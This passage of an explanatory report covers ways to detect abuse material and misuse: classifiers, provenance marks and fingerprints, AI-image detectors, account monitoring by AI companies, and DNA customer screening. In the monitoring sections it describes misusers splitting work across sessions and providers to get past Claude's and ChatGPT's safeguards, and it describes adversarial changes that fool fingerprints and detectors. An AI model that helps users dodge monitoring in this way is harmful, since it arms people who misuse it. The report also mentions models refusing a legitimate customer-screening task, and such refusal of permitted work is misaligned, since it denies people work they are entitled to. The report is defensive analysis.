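The Commission concludes that reviewers confirm the overwhelming majority of automatically flagged material as CSAM. This conclusion depends mostly on figures that don't measure how accurate classifiers are. Google's reviewers rejected only 10 of 1,834 flagged items in 2024, but those flags came from hash matching. Meta's error rate of 0.12% counts only decisions it reversed, so it leaves out mistakes that nobody successfully challenged.

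The Polish result is the best documented of the three, but it covers only explicitness and can't be used to predict the error rate on a live service. Nearly two-thirds of the test images were explicit, and many of the others were unusually hard to classify. If the prototype wrongly flagged 10% of harmless images, 10 million harmless uploads would produce a million false alarms. The true rate on everyday photographs is probably lower, but the accuracy figure doesn't show by how much.

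### Whether existing tools would be enough

Kale and colleagues argue that protecting children from AI-generated abuse requires new safety methods, partly because existing ones assume access to data that developers can't legally hold. They also describe the opposing view that companies mainly need to apply existing methods more strongly and consistently. On this view, data filtering, adversarial testing and monitoring face similar problems with disinformation and other harmful content, so child safety needs no separate approach. Others would prioritize education, victim support and legal changes over new technology.

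Gaps in how companies use existing tools support the opponents' case. eSafety asked eight large companies about the second half of 2024. Most of their services used tools to detect new abuse material, but Apple's iCloud, Microsoft's OneDrive and Outlook, Skype and Gmail did not. Snap didn't use them on private chats unless somebody reported the material. The regulator did not technically test every answer, but the companies had little reason to report gaps that didn't exist. In a later report, eSafety still listed insufficient detection of newly created material among the main risks.

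Services without a detector could probably find more new material with existing tools. Wider use alone would not show how much those tools miss or whether they still work on a new generator's output. Establishing that is a separate problem for new testing methods to address, and legal limits on testing make it hard. Sexton, who defends detecting unknown material, also calls for human oversight and a way for wrongly flagged people to seek redress.

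Britain is moving towards wider use of these classifiers. Ofcom's *Statement* (2026), published in November, says that certain services should use technology that can detect previously unidentified CSAM. Martin (2026), in *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules*, reports that this applies to large platforms and only to content that users share publicly. The rules would take effect in February 2027 if Parliament approves them. Ofcom also has separate powers to require particular detection tools, but ministers have yet to approve minimum accuracy standards for those tools. MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026) reports that Ofcom preferred accreditation by audit to mandatory independent testing.

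## Marks and records that show where an item came from

Provenance methods provide evidence of who or what made an item, while classifiers try to judge whether it is harmful. That evidence may be a signed record attached to the file, a hidden signal in the content, or a fingerprint that the AI company stores when it generates the item.

### Origin and harm

OpenAI lets developers check whether a picture came from its models. OpenAI has published a sample result, which lists the company that signed the picture, the model and the time of generation. The check would return the same kind of result whether or not the picture was abusive.

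The main standard for signed records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. C2PA states that a valid record shows that the information is intact and comes from a recognised signer, not that the content is true.

Marks are a poor way to find abuse. If people upload a million marked pictures and 100 are abusive, blocking every marked picture would stop those 100 along with 999,900 harmless ones.

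Knowing where an image came from is more useful once somebody knows that it is abusive. Kale and colleagues note that provenance can help investigators identify victims and can alert developers that their model is producing abusive images. If someone has used AI to alter a photograph of real abuse, a C2PA record can list that photograph as a source. But the record usually doesn't contain the photograph, so a later viewer has to rely on checks the editing software made at the time.

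### Signed metadata

C2PA's records are called Content Credentials, and they work as follows:

1. The program that makes or edits a picture writes statements about it, such as when it was made and what edits followed. A standard field identifies anything an AI system did.
2. The program computes a cryptographic hash of the picture and adds it to the record.
3. It signs the record with a private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but only the holder of the private key can produce it.
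4. It usually stores the signed record inside the picture file.
5. Later, a viewer's software recomputes the hash, checks the signature and looks for the signer on a list of trusted signers.

C2PA (2025) also maintains a list of trusted services that certify the time of signing. Software can use the certified time to confirm years later that the key was valid when the signer used it, according to C2PA's *Content Credentials*.

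Changing a single pixel breaks the match between the picture and its record, so tampering is easy to detect. But the record can easily be lost altogether, and OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) lists uploads, downloads, resizing, screenshots and changes of file format among the causes. A screenshot is a new file that never had the record. C2PA therefore allows software to find a lost record through a watermark or a fingerprint.

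### Watermarks

An image watermark is a string of bits, called a payload, that software hides in the pixels. One neural network encodes the bits as changes too small for most viewers to notice, and another reads them from a later copy. Developers can also train a generator so that every picture it produces already contains the watermark.

Compression and other processing damage some of the bits, so a checker may accept a partial match. Kazempourradi and colleagues tested a watermark called PixelSeal, which has a payload of 256 bits. An unmarked picture should match any given payload at about 128 bits, as two unrelated PDQ fingerprints would. The researchers required at least 167 matching bits. The probability that an unmarked picture reaches that number by accident is

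*P* = Σ C(256, *i*) / 2<sup>256</sup>, summed from *i* = 167 to 256,

or about 6 in 10 million. After ordinary JPEG compression, only 32% of the marked pictures kept all 256 bits, but every one passed the test.

This probability applies when the checker knows which payload to expect. If a company gave each picture its own payload and compared an unmarked picture with ten million payloads, it would get about six accidental matches on average, so it would need a stricter threshold. Giving all its pictures the same payload would avoid the problem, but a match would then identify only the company.

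OpenAI added SynthID, a watermark from Google DeepMind, to its images in May 2026 and to audio in July. In October it began extending its provenance work to text in the European Union. In August, Anthropic had set out its plans for marking Claude's text, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026).

A common way to mark text is to alter the model's choice of words. A secret key divides the possible next words into two halves, and the model slightly favours one half. If 65% of the words in a marked text come from the favoured half, compared with 50% in ordinary writing, a 200-word text scores about four standard deviations above chance. A 50-word email scores only about two, which many ordinary emails would reach by chance. Short scam messages are therefore hard to identify this way, and rewording a text weakens the signal further.

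### Fingerprints stored at generation

A company that runs its own model can also keep a record of the pictures it generates without marking them. It stores a fingerprint of each picture, perhaps with the time and the account. To check a suspect picture, it computes that picture's fingerprint and searches the stored ones for a match.

Matching against a company's record of the pictures it has generated is known-item matching with a list written at creation. The entry exists before anyone can share the picture, so *k*, the number of deliveries before listing, is zero. Matching can therefore recognise a picture that someone uploads only once, which isn't possible with an ordinary list of harmful items. However, the list contains everything the company has generated, and nearly all of it is harmless, so a match shows where a picture came from but not whether it is harmful.

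Such a list could also become very long. If a company stored a billion fingerprints and the false-match rate was one in 10<sup>7</sup> comparisons, each unrelated picture would produce 100 false matches on average. Reducing that to one false match per hundred unrelated pictures would require a rate of one in 10<sup>11</sup>. The strictest rate that Kazempourradi and colleagues could test was one in 10<sup>8</sup>.

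Stored fingerprints can also reveal information about the pictures. The researchers trained software to reconstruct thumbnails from fingerprints, and for some neural-network fingerprints the thumbnails had recognisable colours, layouts and types of object. They recommend that companies keep detailed fingerprints on their own servers and publish only versions scrambled with a secret key.

A company that uses both methods should compute the fingerprint after adding the watermark. With one standard image fingerprint, 62% of pictures no longer matched their originals after watermarking.

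### What survives alteration

Kazempourradi and colleagues, who work for a provenance software company, published their benchmark in October 2026. They watermarked images, audio and video, stored fingerprints of the same items, and then altered copies of the images in 35 ways, the audio in 20 and the video in 24. The alterations included compression, resizing, cropping, rotation, added noise, captions and simulated re-recording.

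The table shows how often each method recognised an altered copy, and how often it wrongly reacted to an item that had no watermark or stored fingerprint:

| Watermark and fingerprint | Watermark worked | Fingerprint worked | At least one worked | False watermark detections | False fingerprint matches |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Images: TrustMark and DINOv2 | 62% | 61% | 69% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
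| Audio: AudioSeal and Chromaprint | 24% | 67% | 71% | 0.01% | 1.6% |
| Video: Video Seal and ISCC | 92% | 62% | 92% | 0% | 6.2% |

The 92% for video comes from an easier test. The researchers checked whether each clip contained the payload they expected, while the software had to recover the exact payload from images and audio. The video result therefore doesn't show that the watermark could identify an unknown clip. The video fingerprint's false match rate is also imprecise, because the researchers set its threshold using only 20 source clips and measured the rate on 20 more.

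A company could lower TrustMark's 2.7% false-positive rate by checking each decoded payload against a list of those it has issued. The false positives arise because TrustMark's software, which corrects damaged payloads, sometimes turns the random bits of an unmarked picture into a valid payload. There are 2<sup>61</sup> possible payloads, or about 2 × 10<sup>18</sup>, so even with a billion in use, a random one would almost never be on the list.

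Ordinary compression, resizing and brightness changes did little harm to the best image methods. Watermarks and fingerprints both often failed when a picture's geometry changed a lot or when the picture became a small part of a larger one. They failed on partly different images, so using both recognised more copies than using either alone.

These results cover everyday processing and only openly available models, so they don't show how well SynthID performs. The researchers also attacked the fingerprints, but not the watermarks. With nearly invisible changes, they made every neural-network image fingerprint miss the picture it should have matched. They could also make unrelated pictures match a stored one, which would let someone give a picture a false origin. The best copy detectors were the easiest to fool this way. The researchers therefore advise treating a match as a lead to confirm,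 not as proof of where the picture came from.

### Detecting AI images without a mark

If a picture has no mark, software can look for traces that generators tend to leave. *Training-free Detection of AI-generated images via Cropping Robustness* (Choi, Lee and Lee, 2025) describes the detector WaRPAD. It slightly reduces the fine detail in each part of a picture and measures how much a neural network's description of that part changes. The network learned from real photographs, so its descriptions of real photographs should change less than its descriptions of generated pictures.

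WaRPAD's performance depended heavily on which model generated the images. Its AUC was 99.9% for GLIDE but only 42% for DALL-E 3, below the 50% expected from guessing. The team tested six other detectors on the same images, and all of them also scored below 50% for DALL-E 3.

Detectors have become less accurate as generators have improved. Hashmi, Elsayed and colleagues (2026), in *Certification of Real Images through Calibrated Content Authentication*, tested twenty detectors on images from ten generators. The best detector available when each generator came out was 99.5% accurate on generators from 2022 and 76% on those from 2026.

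In a separate test, the researchers used 1,000 real images and 1,000 generated by models the detectors had not been trained on. Seven detectors classified almost everything as real, correctly identifying at least 96% of the real images but no more than 5.5% of the generated ones. The best detector, OmniAID, was 93% accurate. It caught 917 generated images and wrongly flagged 52 real ones. The image models date from 2022 to 2024, so OmniAID may do worse on current ones.

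Even with OmniAID's error rate, about 85% of flagged images would be real on a service where one upload in 100 was generated. Most of the correctly flagged images would be harmless too, since the detector tests whether an image is AI-generated, not whether it is abusive.

Processing makes detection less predictable. Choi and colleagues report that WaRPAD withstood image corruption better than the other detectors they tested. Video detectors did poorly on social media clips, which have usually been compressed and edited several times. The best of three detectors that Hashmi and colleagues tested on 100 such videos had an AUC of only 61.5%. Deliberate attacks were far more damaging. When the researchers made small changes designed to fool each image detector, all twenty fell below 2% accuracy.

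### Certifying real images

Hashmi and colleagues propose certifying some images as real and making no claim about the rest. Their October 2026 method tests whether known generators can reproduce a picture:

1. The software takes a caption of the picture and runs a generator backwards to estimate the random noise from which it could have made the picture.
2. It runs the generator forwards from that noise to produce a reconstruction.
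3. It compares the reconstruction with the original in pixels, structure, appearance and meaning, and combines the results into one score. A poor reconstruction gets a high score.
4. If any generator reproduces the picture closely, the software makes no claim, because someone could have made the picture with that generator. If every generator fails, it certifies the picture as real.

To set the threshold for each generator, the researchers scored pictures they knew were generated and found the score that only 1% of them exceeded. About 1% of similar generated pictures should then receive a false certificate. The researchers had 1,000 generated pictures for this, so each threshold depends on at most the ten highest scores, and the true rate could differ noticeably from 1%.

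The score separated real from generated images with an AUC of about 89%. The researchers also set a slightly stricter threshold to withstand small deliberate changes to a picture, but it doesn't cover some edits, such as combining parts of several images.

Hashmi and colleagues then applied the method to 3,000 Reddit images. They reconstructed the images with one generator, Stable Diffusion 3, and compared the same scores against five thresholds. They report that 1,116 images resisted reproduction by a 2022 generator, but only 55 to 79 resisted generators from 2024. The drop reflects stricter thresholds, not how five generators performed on these images. The collection also included AI art, and nobody had established how many of the pictures were real, so the counts don't give the share of real photographs that the method can certify.

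Certificates are still likely to become rarer as generators learn to reproduce more kinds of photograph. The method also needs a copy of the generator, so it can't test private models. Checking one image against one generator takes about 12 seconds on a professional graphics card, so a million images would take about 135 days. That is fast enough for a newsroom or a court examining a few pictures, but too slow for screening every upload.

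A picture without a certificate may still be real, so investigators can't safely set it aside.

### Verified senders and signed software

Email has had provenance checks for years. Under the Sender Policy Framework (SPF), a domain owner, such as a bank, publishes a list of servers allowed to send its mail. Under DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM), the sending server signs each message, and the receiving service checks the signature with a public key the domain owner has published. A third standard, DMARC, lets the owner ask other mail services to reject messages that list its domain as the sender but fail these checks.

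These checks make it harder to forge a bank's address, but a criminal can register a similar-looking domain and set up all three correctly. A message from a hijacked account at the real bank also passes. In both cases the checks work as designed, because the message came from the domain it names.

Software publishers sign their programs in much the same way. A company called a certificate authority verifies the publisher's identity and issues a certificate. The publisher then signs a cryptographic hash of each program, and the customer's operating system can check that the program hasn't changed since. The signature doesn't show that the program is safe, because criminals can steal a publisher's key or obtain a certificate through a company they control. The fake recipe app that Unit 42 investigated carried a valid company signature.

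Attackers can reuse a certificate, just as they can reuse a domain. Once analysts link the certificate to an attack, they can block other programs signed with it, even new ones.

### Why a missing mark proves nothing

Many generated pictures have no readable mark. OpenAI acknowledges that metadata can disappear and watermarks can degrade as content moves online. Open-weight models create a larger gap because people who run them on their own computers can skip the marking step or modify the model to stop it adding a watermark. Most AI-generated abuse imagery comes from open-weight models. Kale and colleagues call for research on models whose output would become much worse if someone tried to train the watermark out of them.

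The European Union's AI Act requires providers of generative systems to mark their output in a form that software can read. Since December 2, 2026, this duty has also covered systems that were on the market before August 2, according to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026). Companies that don't comply risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Act doesn't prescribe a marking method or set how many marks must survive, and people can still remove the marks.

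A missing mark is only weak evidence that an image is a photograph, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose that half of the realistic images in a collection are generated and the rest are photographs. Companies that mark their output made 40% of the generated images, and 60% of those marks survive, so 24% of the generated images have a readable mark. The other 76% have none, and neither do the photographs. If an image has no mark, the probability that it is generated falls only from 50% to about 43%. If open-weight models had made nearly all the generated images and just 5% had a readable mark, the probability would fall only to 49%.

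OpenAI's public checking tool gives an inconclusive result when it finds no mark. C2PA advises against judging a picture solely by whether it has Content Credentials, because they are optional.

A missing mark is informative only when the supposed source marks everything and the marks normally survive. If a bank signs all its email, an unsigned message in its name is suspicious. But there is no reason to expect a mark on a picture from an unknown source.

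## Monitoring accounts and patterns of use

Usage-pattern monitoring looks for misuse in what an account, a customer or a group of linked accounts does over time. It can find misuse even when no single item looks harmful. It resembles behavioural malware detection, but tracks people instead of programs.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a user who claimed to be a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau. The user asked Claude to find suppliers, draft requests for quotes and write tender documents. Each request seemed mundane, but together they showed an effort to buy European-made goods through other countries, which the user described in their own briefings as a way around European trade controls.

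### How a monitoring system works

Companies keep the details secret, but a typical system has six steps:

1. **Collect events.** The company logs sign-ups, logins, payments, requests and refusals.
2. **Build features.** Software turns the log into measurements, such as how many requests the model refused in a week or how many accounts share a payment card.
3. **Link accounts.** Anthropic traced one account's logins to relay servers that a group of banned accounts had also used. In OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025), someone had reportedly sent phishing messages from the same email address that registered a ChatGPT account.
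4. **Score over time.** Each suspicious event raises the score of an account or group, and older events may gradually count for less.
5. **Investigate.** A person examines the activity and tries to work out its purpose and who is responsible.
6. **Restrict or report.** The company can ban the accounts, ask for proof of identity, or inform the police and other companies.

Some investigations start with outside tips. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, the company uses leads from partners and public sources as well as its own detection tools. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes an investigation that was prompted by a lead from WhatsApp and uncovered a Cambodian group running investment, romance and gambling scams.

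### When weak signals add up

Suppose that an AI company has a million accounts and that people misusing its model hold 1,000 of them. A crude filter flags 10% of the misusers' requests and 1% of everyone else's. The company could judge each account on a single request, or wait for 100 requests and count the flags:

| Rule for flagging an account | Misusers flagged | Ordinary users flagged | Precision |
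|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The filter flags its one request | 100 | 9,990 | 1% |
| At least 6 flags in 100 requests | 942 | 534 | 64% |
| At least 8 flags in 100 requests | 794 | 8 | 99% |

The filter is nearly useless for one request but informative over 100, because misusers collect ten flags on average and ordinary users only one.

This calculation assumes that the filter's mistakes are independent and that every ordinary user has the same small chance of a flag on each request. Real mistakes often share a cause. Suppose a tenth of ordinary users are nurses, crime novelists, security students and others whose everyday questions trigger the filter 10% of the time, and that it never flags other ordinary users. The overall false positive rate is still 1%, but this tenth collects flags as quickly as the misusers do. The six-flag rule would flag about 94,000 of them, and precision would fall back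 to 1%. Waiting for more requests wouldn't help, since both groups would keep collecting flags at the same rate.

A signal with a different cause would help. If 30% of the misusers but only 0.1% of the nurses and novelists paid with a card that a banned account had also used, a shared card would multiply the odds of misuse by 300. About three-quarters of the accounts with six flags and a shared card would then belong to misusers. This works only if harmless users who trigger the filter aren't unusually likely to share cards, as students in one laboratory might be.

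### What AI companies have found

In April 2026, Anthropic discovered a Chinese studio running more than 20 dating apps, on which Claude wrote messages for over 4,700 fake personas. These personas talked to at least 25,000 users in two weeks. The studio's instructions to the model looked like those of an ordinary role-play app, and Anthropic found that the deception wasn't visible in any single conversation.

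In another case, a group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The group spread its work over many sessions so that none revealed the whole project. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests but not all, and its investigators later banned the accounts they could connect with the group. By then the group had test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and had built a simulation tool that didn't need Claude. Account monitoring found misuse that request filters had partly missed, but only after the group had received considerable help.

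The largest groups of linked accounts were trying to copy the models through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba, who used thousands of fraudulent accounts. OpenAI tied more than 15,000 accounts to a single campaign, according to The News International's *ChatGPT under attack?* (2026). Distillation requires a huge number of requests, so it is easier to notice than a crime that requires only a few answers.

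OpenAI's investigators also follow evidence outside their own service. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes how an inquiry into AI-generated social media posts led to a wider operation promoting a supposed Israeli think tank. The operation had copied academic work and disguised its Russian origins. A detector that checked only the posts would probably have missed most of the operation.

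Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a study of 832 accounts banned for malicious activity, found that the least skilled attackers used about 16 distinct techniques and the most skilled about 20. The number of techniques was therefore a poor guide to how dangerous an account was. A better guide was whether the user had built software that let the model carry out several stages of an attack with little human input. Because the study covered only banned accounts, it can't show how well either sign separates attackers from legitimate security researchers.

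### Case counts and recall

Anthropic (2025) reported banning 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025, and Anthropic (2026) reported banning 1.45 million in the second half. The increase could reflect more misuse, better detection or more users. The bans also cover many kinds of violation, including use from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its service.

Recall can't be calculated from either total without knowing how many misusing accounts Anthropic failed to find. The threat reports don't supply this number either, and they cover the cases Anthropic considered most notable and novel, not a representative sample. Companies also struggle to measure the harm in the cases they find. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a romance scam that may have involved hundreds of targets at a time, but this estimate comes mainly from what the scammers typed into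 ChatGPT, and OpenAI couldn't verify it.

A company could estimate recall by having testers open accounts and imitate misuse. If its monitoring found 70 of 100 test accounts, recall for that type of misuse would be about 70%, though real offenders might behave differently. Reviewing accounts at random would avoid that problem, but, as with images, reviewers would have to examine many harmless ones to find a few cases of misuse. *Thoughts on child safety on commodity platforms* describes a system that finds half of abusive accounts at 95% precision, a rare example with figures for both recall and precision.

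Appeals give a partial view of wrongful bans. In the second half of 2025, Anthropic received 52,000 appeals and overturned 1,700 bans, which is 3.3% of appeals and 0.12% of all bans. If the bans that nobody appealed were wrong as often as the appealed ones, about 47,000 bans would have been mistakes. The true number may be much lower, because people who know they broke the rules have less reason to appeal. It could also be higher if many wrongly banned users gave up or if reviewers repeated the original mistake.

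### Checking people who order DNA

DNA suppliers can examine the customer as well as the sequence. Carter, Boldrini and Alexanian (2026), in *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis*, compared four sets of rules and guidance from 2024 and found broad agreement that suppliers should verify every customer's identity. If an order contains a sequence of concern, suppliers should also check that the customer is a legitimate researcher with a legitimate use for it.

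For an ordinary order, a supplier might check the customer's name against government watchlists and confirm that the email address belongs to the stated institution. For a sequence of concern, it might also hold a video call, ask for official identification, look up the customer's publications, or ask the institution's biosafety officer to approve the order.

Legitimate customers fail some of these checks. According to Carter and colleagues, scientists at established universities in parts of sub-Saharan Africa commonly use private email accounts. A customer may share a name with somebody on a watchlist, and some reputable laboratories have no formal approval process. Many customers also give only "research purposes" as the reason for their order.

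Customer checks are expensive because people have to do them. In Britain, checking the customer is estimated to cost £73 for each flagged order, compared with £0.53 for checking the sequence.

### A test of AI-assisted customer checks

Acelas, Palya and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening*, tested whether language models could gather the information more cheaply. They built 41 customer profiles from real researchers and paired each with a simulated order for a sequence of concern. Screeners had to decide whether to raise a flag on four points:

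- whether the customer worked at the stated institution
- whether the institution did life sciences research
- whether the email domain belonged to it
- whether the customer or institution was on a sanctions list

They also searched for earlier work related to the order. The researchers tried five language models, each with web search alone and with extra databases, which made ten set-ups. Two of the paper's authors, both with experience of customer screening, did the same tasks by hand. The best set-up was Gemini 2.5 Pro with the extra databases:

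| | Best AI set-up | Human screeners |
|---|---:|---:|
| Correct flag decisions | 90.2% | 89.0% |
| Cost per customer | $1.18 | $14.04 |
| Time per customer | 2.5 minutes | 15.6 minutes |

The AI costs and times include a human review of the model's report. The difference in accuracy is about two decisions out of 164, and the study was too small to reliably detect a gap of less than about 10 percentage points. It is therefore much stronger evidence for the cost saving than for equal accuracy. The human screeners had no specific training for the task, whereas the researchers had refined the models' instructions over several rounds.

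Even with 90% accuracy per decision, all four decisions would be correct for only about two-thirds of customers if errors were independent. Acelas and colleagues recommend that a person keep the final decision on whether to ship.

The researchers examined 126 wrong decisions from all the screeners. About 40% conflicted with the study's criteria for a flag, about 26% missed information that other screeners had found, and 21% had no usable answer. Screeners repeatedly failed to flag reputable researchers in China who used personal email addresses. For Chinese customers, 15% of the AI set-ups' email-domain checks ended in a missed flag, compared with under 5% in other regions. Carter and colleagues' example from Africa suggests that many such flags would be for legitimate researchers, so correcting this mistake might improve the score more than security.

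The researchers found a more worrying weakness in a small additional test, which used an invented customer whose supposed employer had a name and web address much like those of a real Belgian company. All ten set-ups caught most of the other warning signs, but eight accepted the false employer, mostly because they relied on information about the real company.

The main result comes from real researchers who weren't trying to deceive anyone, so it doesn't show how many malicious customers the models would catch. The profiles came from people with publications, patents or other public records. Students and laboratory technicians often have none, so they would probably be harder to verify. All five models date from before November 2025, and current ones may do better. The study left out some models, including GPT-5, because they often refused the task.

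### Linking DNA orders

A supplier that keeps records by customer can compare a new order with earlier ones. Someone might buy parts of a sequence months apart, each too short to identify. Software could join the parts and screen the result. It could also link customers who use the same delivery address or payment card, as AI companies do with accounts.

If a customer buys from several suppliers, each one sees only the orders placed with it. Carter and colleagues' comparison lists more than two dozen screening practices, but sharing order information between suppliers isn't one of them. The opinion article *It's not safe to leave biosecurity to the honor system*, in The Scientist, argues that future screening systems should detect attempts to split up dangerous designs.

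Suppliers also handle the same order differently. In June 2025 NIST ordered three rings of DNA containing regions that laboratories use to detect smallpox, mpox and related viruses. The first supplier flagged the smallpox sequence and required further customer checks. NIST then sent the order to other suppliers, whose ordering and screening processes varied. A customer rejected by one supplier may therefore face less strict checks at another.

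A shared register of refused customers would reduce this problem but spread mistakes. A legitimate researcher with incomplete paperwork could lose access to every supplier. Suppliers would also have to protect their customers' trade secrets, perhaps by comparing orders in coded form, as SecureDNA does when it screens sequences.

### New accounts and divided activity

A new account has no history. In the earlier example, a misuser who made only ten requests would receive one flag on average and almost never reach six. Offenders can also replace banned accounts. In May 2026 Anthropic banned accounts behind a platform that gave virologists access to Claude from countries Anthropic doesn't serve. The operator regained access within days, and within weeks was using subscriptions registered to new identities. Linking accounts can transfer suspicion to a new one only if the person reuses something,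 such as a card or a server.

One account can also contain several people's activity. Anthropic found a reseller using one account to serve more than a dozen unrelated customers. One of them had Claude draft a complete grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, in about an hour. A shared account's score is misleading because it mixes that customer's requests with everyone else's.

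Other users divide their work among companies. The dating-app studio used different companies' models for conversation, short replies and pictures, so no company saw the whole operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a repeat offender, probably Russian, who used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently intended for another company's video model. Refusing a request may also move the work elsewhere. ChatGPT refused to help a user linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, but the user's later status reports suggested that the campaign went ahead without its help.

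Companies can partly overcome this by sharing evidence. Anthropic told the other AI companies what it had found about the dating apps, and OpenAI shared signals from the Cambodian scam with other companies and the authorities.

### Privacy and mistaken restrictions

To notice a pattern, a company has to keep records of what its users do, and nearly all of those users are innocent. Some AI services offer zero data retention, which means the provider doesn't store conversations. This protects confidential work, but the virology platform used it to hide what its customers were asking. Anthropic argues that safely offering advanced help with biology requires storing some data and checking users and their institutions.

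A company can reduce the intrusion by having software remove names, summarise conversations and show staff only large groups of similar ones. Staff might then discover a new type of misuse without reading anyone's messages. But the more identifying details the software removes, the less the results help investigators link requests to a particular account.

Even a full record may leave a person's purpose unclear. Anthropic reported five biology cases that it considered worrying, but withheld the researchers' names and did not assert that any of them intended harm. It also searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. A rule that treated everyone at those institutions as a threat would therefore usually be wrong.

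Identity checks can also disadvantage legitimate users. Acelas and colleagues warn that DNA customers face longer reviews when little public information about them is available, which could particularly affect researchers in low- and middle-income countries.

### Models that leave no provider record

If someone runs an open-weight model on their own computer, no AI company has a record of the requests, an account to ban, or refusals to count.

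Some offenders choose local models to avoid being monitored. IWF analysts have seen people on hidden forums advise against using cloud-based models to make CSAM because the company might keep data and trace users. Some forums ban people who try it. This suggests that possible monitoring deters some people from using cloud-based models, but it doesn't show that they produce less abuse material.

Reports to NCMEC of attempts to generate CSAM from uploaded files indicate that other offenders still use hosted services. They may be less experienced or less careful than the forum members, so the cases AI companies find are unlikely to represent all offenders.

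Provider records occasionally reveal local use too. Anthropic learned that a Chinese user developing electronic warfare software was running a private model alongside Claude, because the user had connected both to the same software. If the user had worked only with the private model, Anthropic would have had nothing to investigate. When someone generates an image locally and then shares it online, the platform that receives the upload may be the first company able to detect it.

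## Comparing and combining the methods

Every method in the table depends on something staying the same across cases of misuse. Generative models make it easy to change the item itself, but they are much less useful for changing an offender's payment card or habits.

| Method | What must stay constant | Performance on new items | Typical source of false alarms | Best measured error rate | Where it is unavailable |
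|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known-item matching | The item, or enough of it to stay within the similarity threshold | Misses nearly all of them until someone lists them | Wrong list entries; pictures with the same layout | Altered images: 24.5% missed, at one false match per ten million comparisons | Encrypted messages; services without a list |
| Classifiers | The features that separate harmful items from harmless ones | Can be good if new items share features with the training examples | Harmless items with similar features, such as innocent nudity | Phishing: 2.75% of 363 emails missed, none of 18 legitimate emails flagged. New CSAM: not measured independently | Encrypted messages; harms for which developers have no lawful training data |
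| Provenance | The mark, signed record or stored fingerprint | Can identify the source of the first copy, but not whether it is harmful | Marks on harmless AI-generated items; accidental matches | Altered video: 8% of watermarks missed, no false detections. Finding harmful items: not measured | Unmarked output from open-weight models; files that have lost their marks |
| Usage-pattern monitoring | Habits, payment cards, servers and other links between accounts | Can be good, because no single item has to look harmful | Researchers, novelists and others whose work resembles misuse | Abusive accounts on a platform: half missed, 5% of flags wrong. Misuse of AI models: not measured | Models on people's own computers; new accounts; services that keep no records |

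The error rates don't show which method is best, because they have different denominators. The matching rate is the number of false matches per comparison with a list entry, the phishing rates are per email, and the 5% for abusive accounts is a share of flags. The tests also differed in difficulty, and each operator or researcher chose their own threshold.

A fairer test would run the detectors on the same items, set them to the same false positive rate and compare their recall. Even then, the result would depend on what share of the harmful items were new. Suppose that matching catches 98% of listed items and no new ones, while a classifier catches 80% of both. Matching then has a recall of 88% if 10% of the harmful items are new, but only 49% if half are. The classifier's recall is 80% in both cases, and the two methods are equal when about 18% of the items are new.

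### A layered system

A platform can combine the methods by first running the check that is most reliable and takes the least computation. As an example with invented numbers, suppose it receives 10 million uploads, of which 1,000 are harmful (600 copies of listed images and 400 new ones).

1. **Match known items.** The software finds 588 of the 600 copies, with hardly any false alarms. That leaves 412 harmful images.
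2. **Score the rest.** A classifier with 90% recall and a false positive rate of 0.1% flags 371 of them, along with about 10,000 harmless images.
3. **Add evidence about origin and accounts.** Suppose that 30% of the harmful flagged images, but only 0.1% of the harmless ones, come from accounts linked to a banned user. The platform can then pick out 111 harmful images and 10 harmless ones. If a picture carries a mark from an AI company, investigators also know which company may have records of the person who made it.
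4. **Send uncertain cases to people.** Reviewers start with those 121 images, more than nine-tenths of which are harmful. They then turn to the remaining 10,249, of which about 260 are harmful.

The system finds 959 of the 1,000 harmful images if the reviewers finish the queue, but only 699 if they stop after the first 121. At 30 seconds an image, the rest of the queue takes about 85 hours.

Running matching first also makes the classifier look worse than it is. If the classifier screened all 10 million uploads, about 8% of its flags would be correct. After matching has removed most of the known images, under 4% are correct, even though the classifier recognises new ones just as well.

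A later check can find what an earlier one missed only if it examines the items that the earlier one let through, as the classifier in the example does. If a DNA supplier asks about a customer's purpose only after the sequence software raises a flag, its questions can clear harmless orders but can't catch a redesigned toxin that the software passed. Google's practice of running classifiers only on suspicious Drive accounts has the same limitation.

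### The recall of two detectors together

Suppose that two detectors screen every item and the platform flags whatever either of them flags. Let their recalls be *a* and *b*. The first misses a share 1 − *a* of harmful items. If the misses are independent, the second misses a share 1 − *b* of those, so both miss (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*). Therefore

combined recall = 1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*).

With recalls of 80% and 70%, the combined recall is 1 − 0.2 × 0.3, or 94%.

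Misses are seldom independent, because what makes an item hard for one detector often makes it hard for another. Suppose that half of the harmful images come from a new generator. Both detectors catch all the older images, but one catches 60% of the new generator's images and the other 40%. Their overall recalls are still 80% and 70%. Even if their misses on the new generator's images are independent, together they catch only 1 − 0.4 × 0.6, or 76%, of those images. Combined recall is then 88%, so the pair misses twice as many images as the formula predicts. If the weaker detector missed every image that the better one missed, combined recall would be 80% and the weaker detector would add nothing.

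Kazempourradi and colleagues' tests of provenance methods show how large this effect can be. On altered images, the watermark worked 62% of the time and the fingerprint 61%. If their failures had been independent, the combined rate would have been 85%, but it was 69%. For video, the formula gives a combined rate of 97%, but the actual rate was 92%, the same as for the watermark alone.

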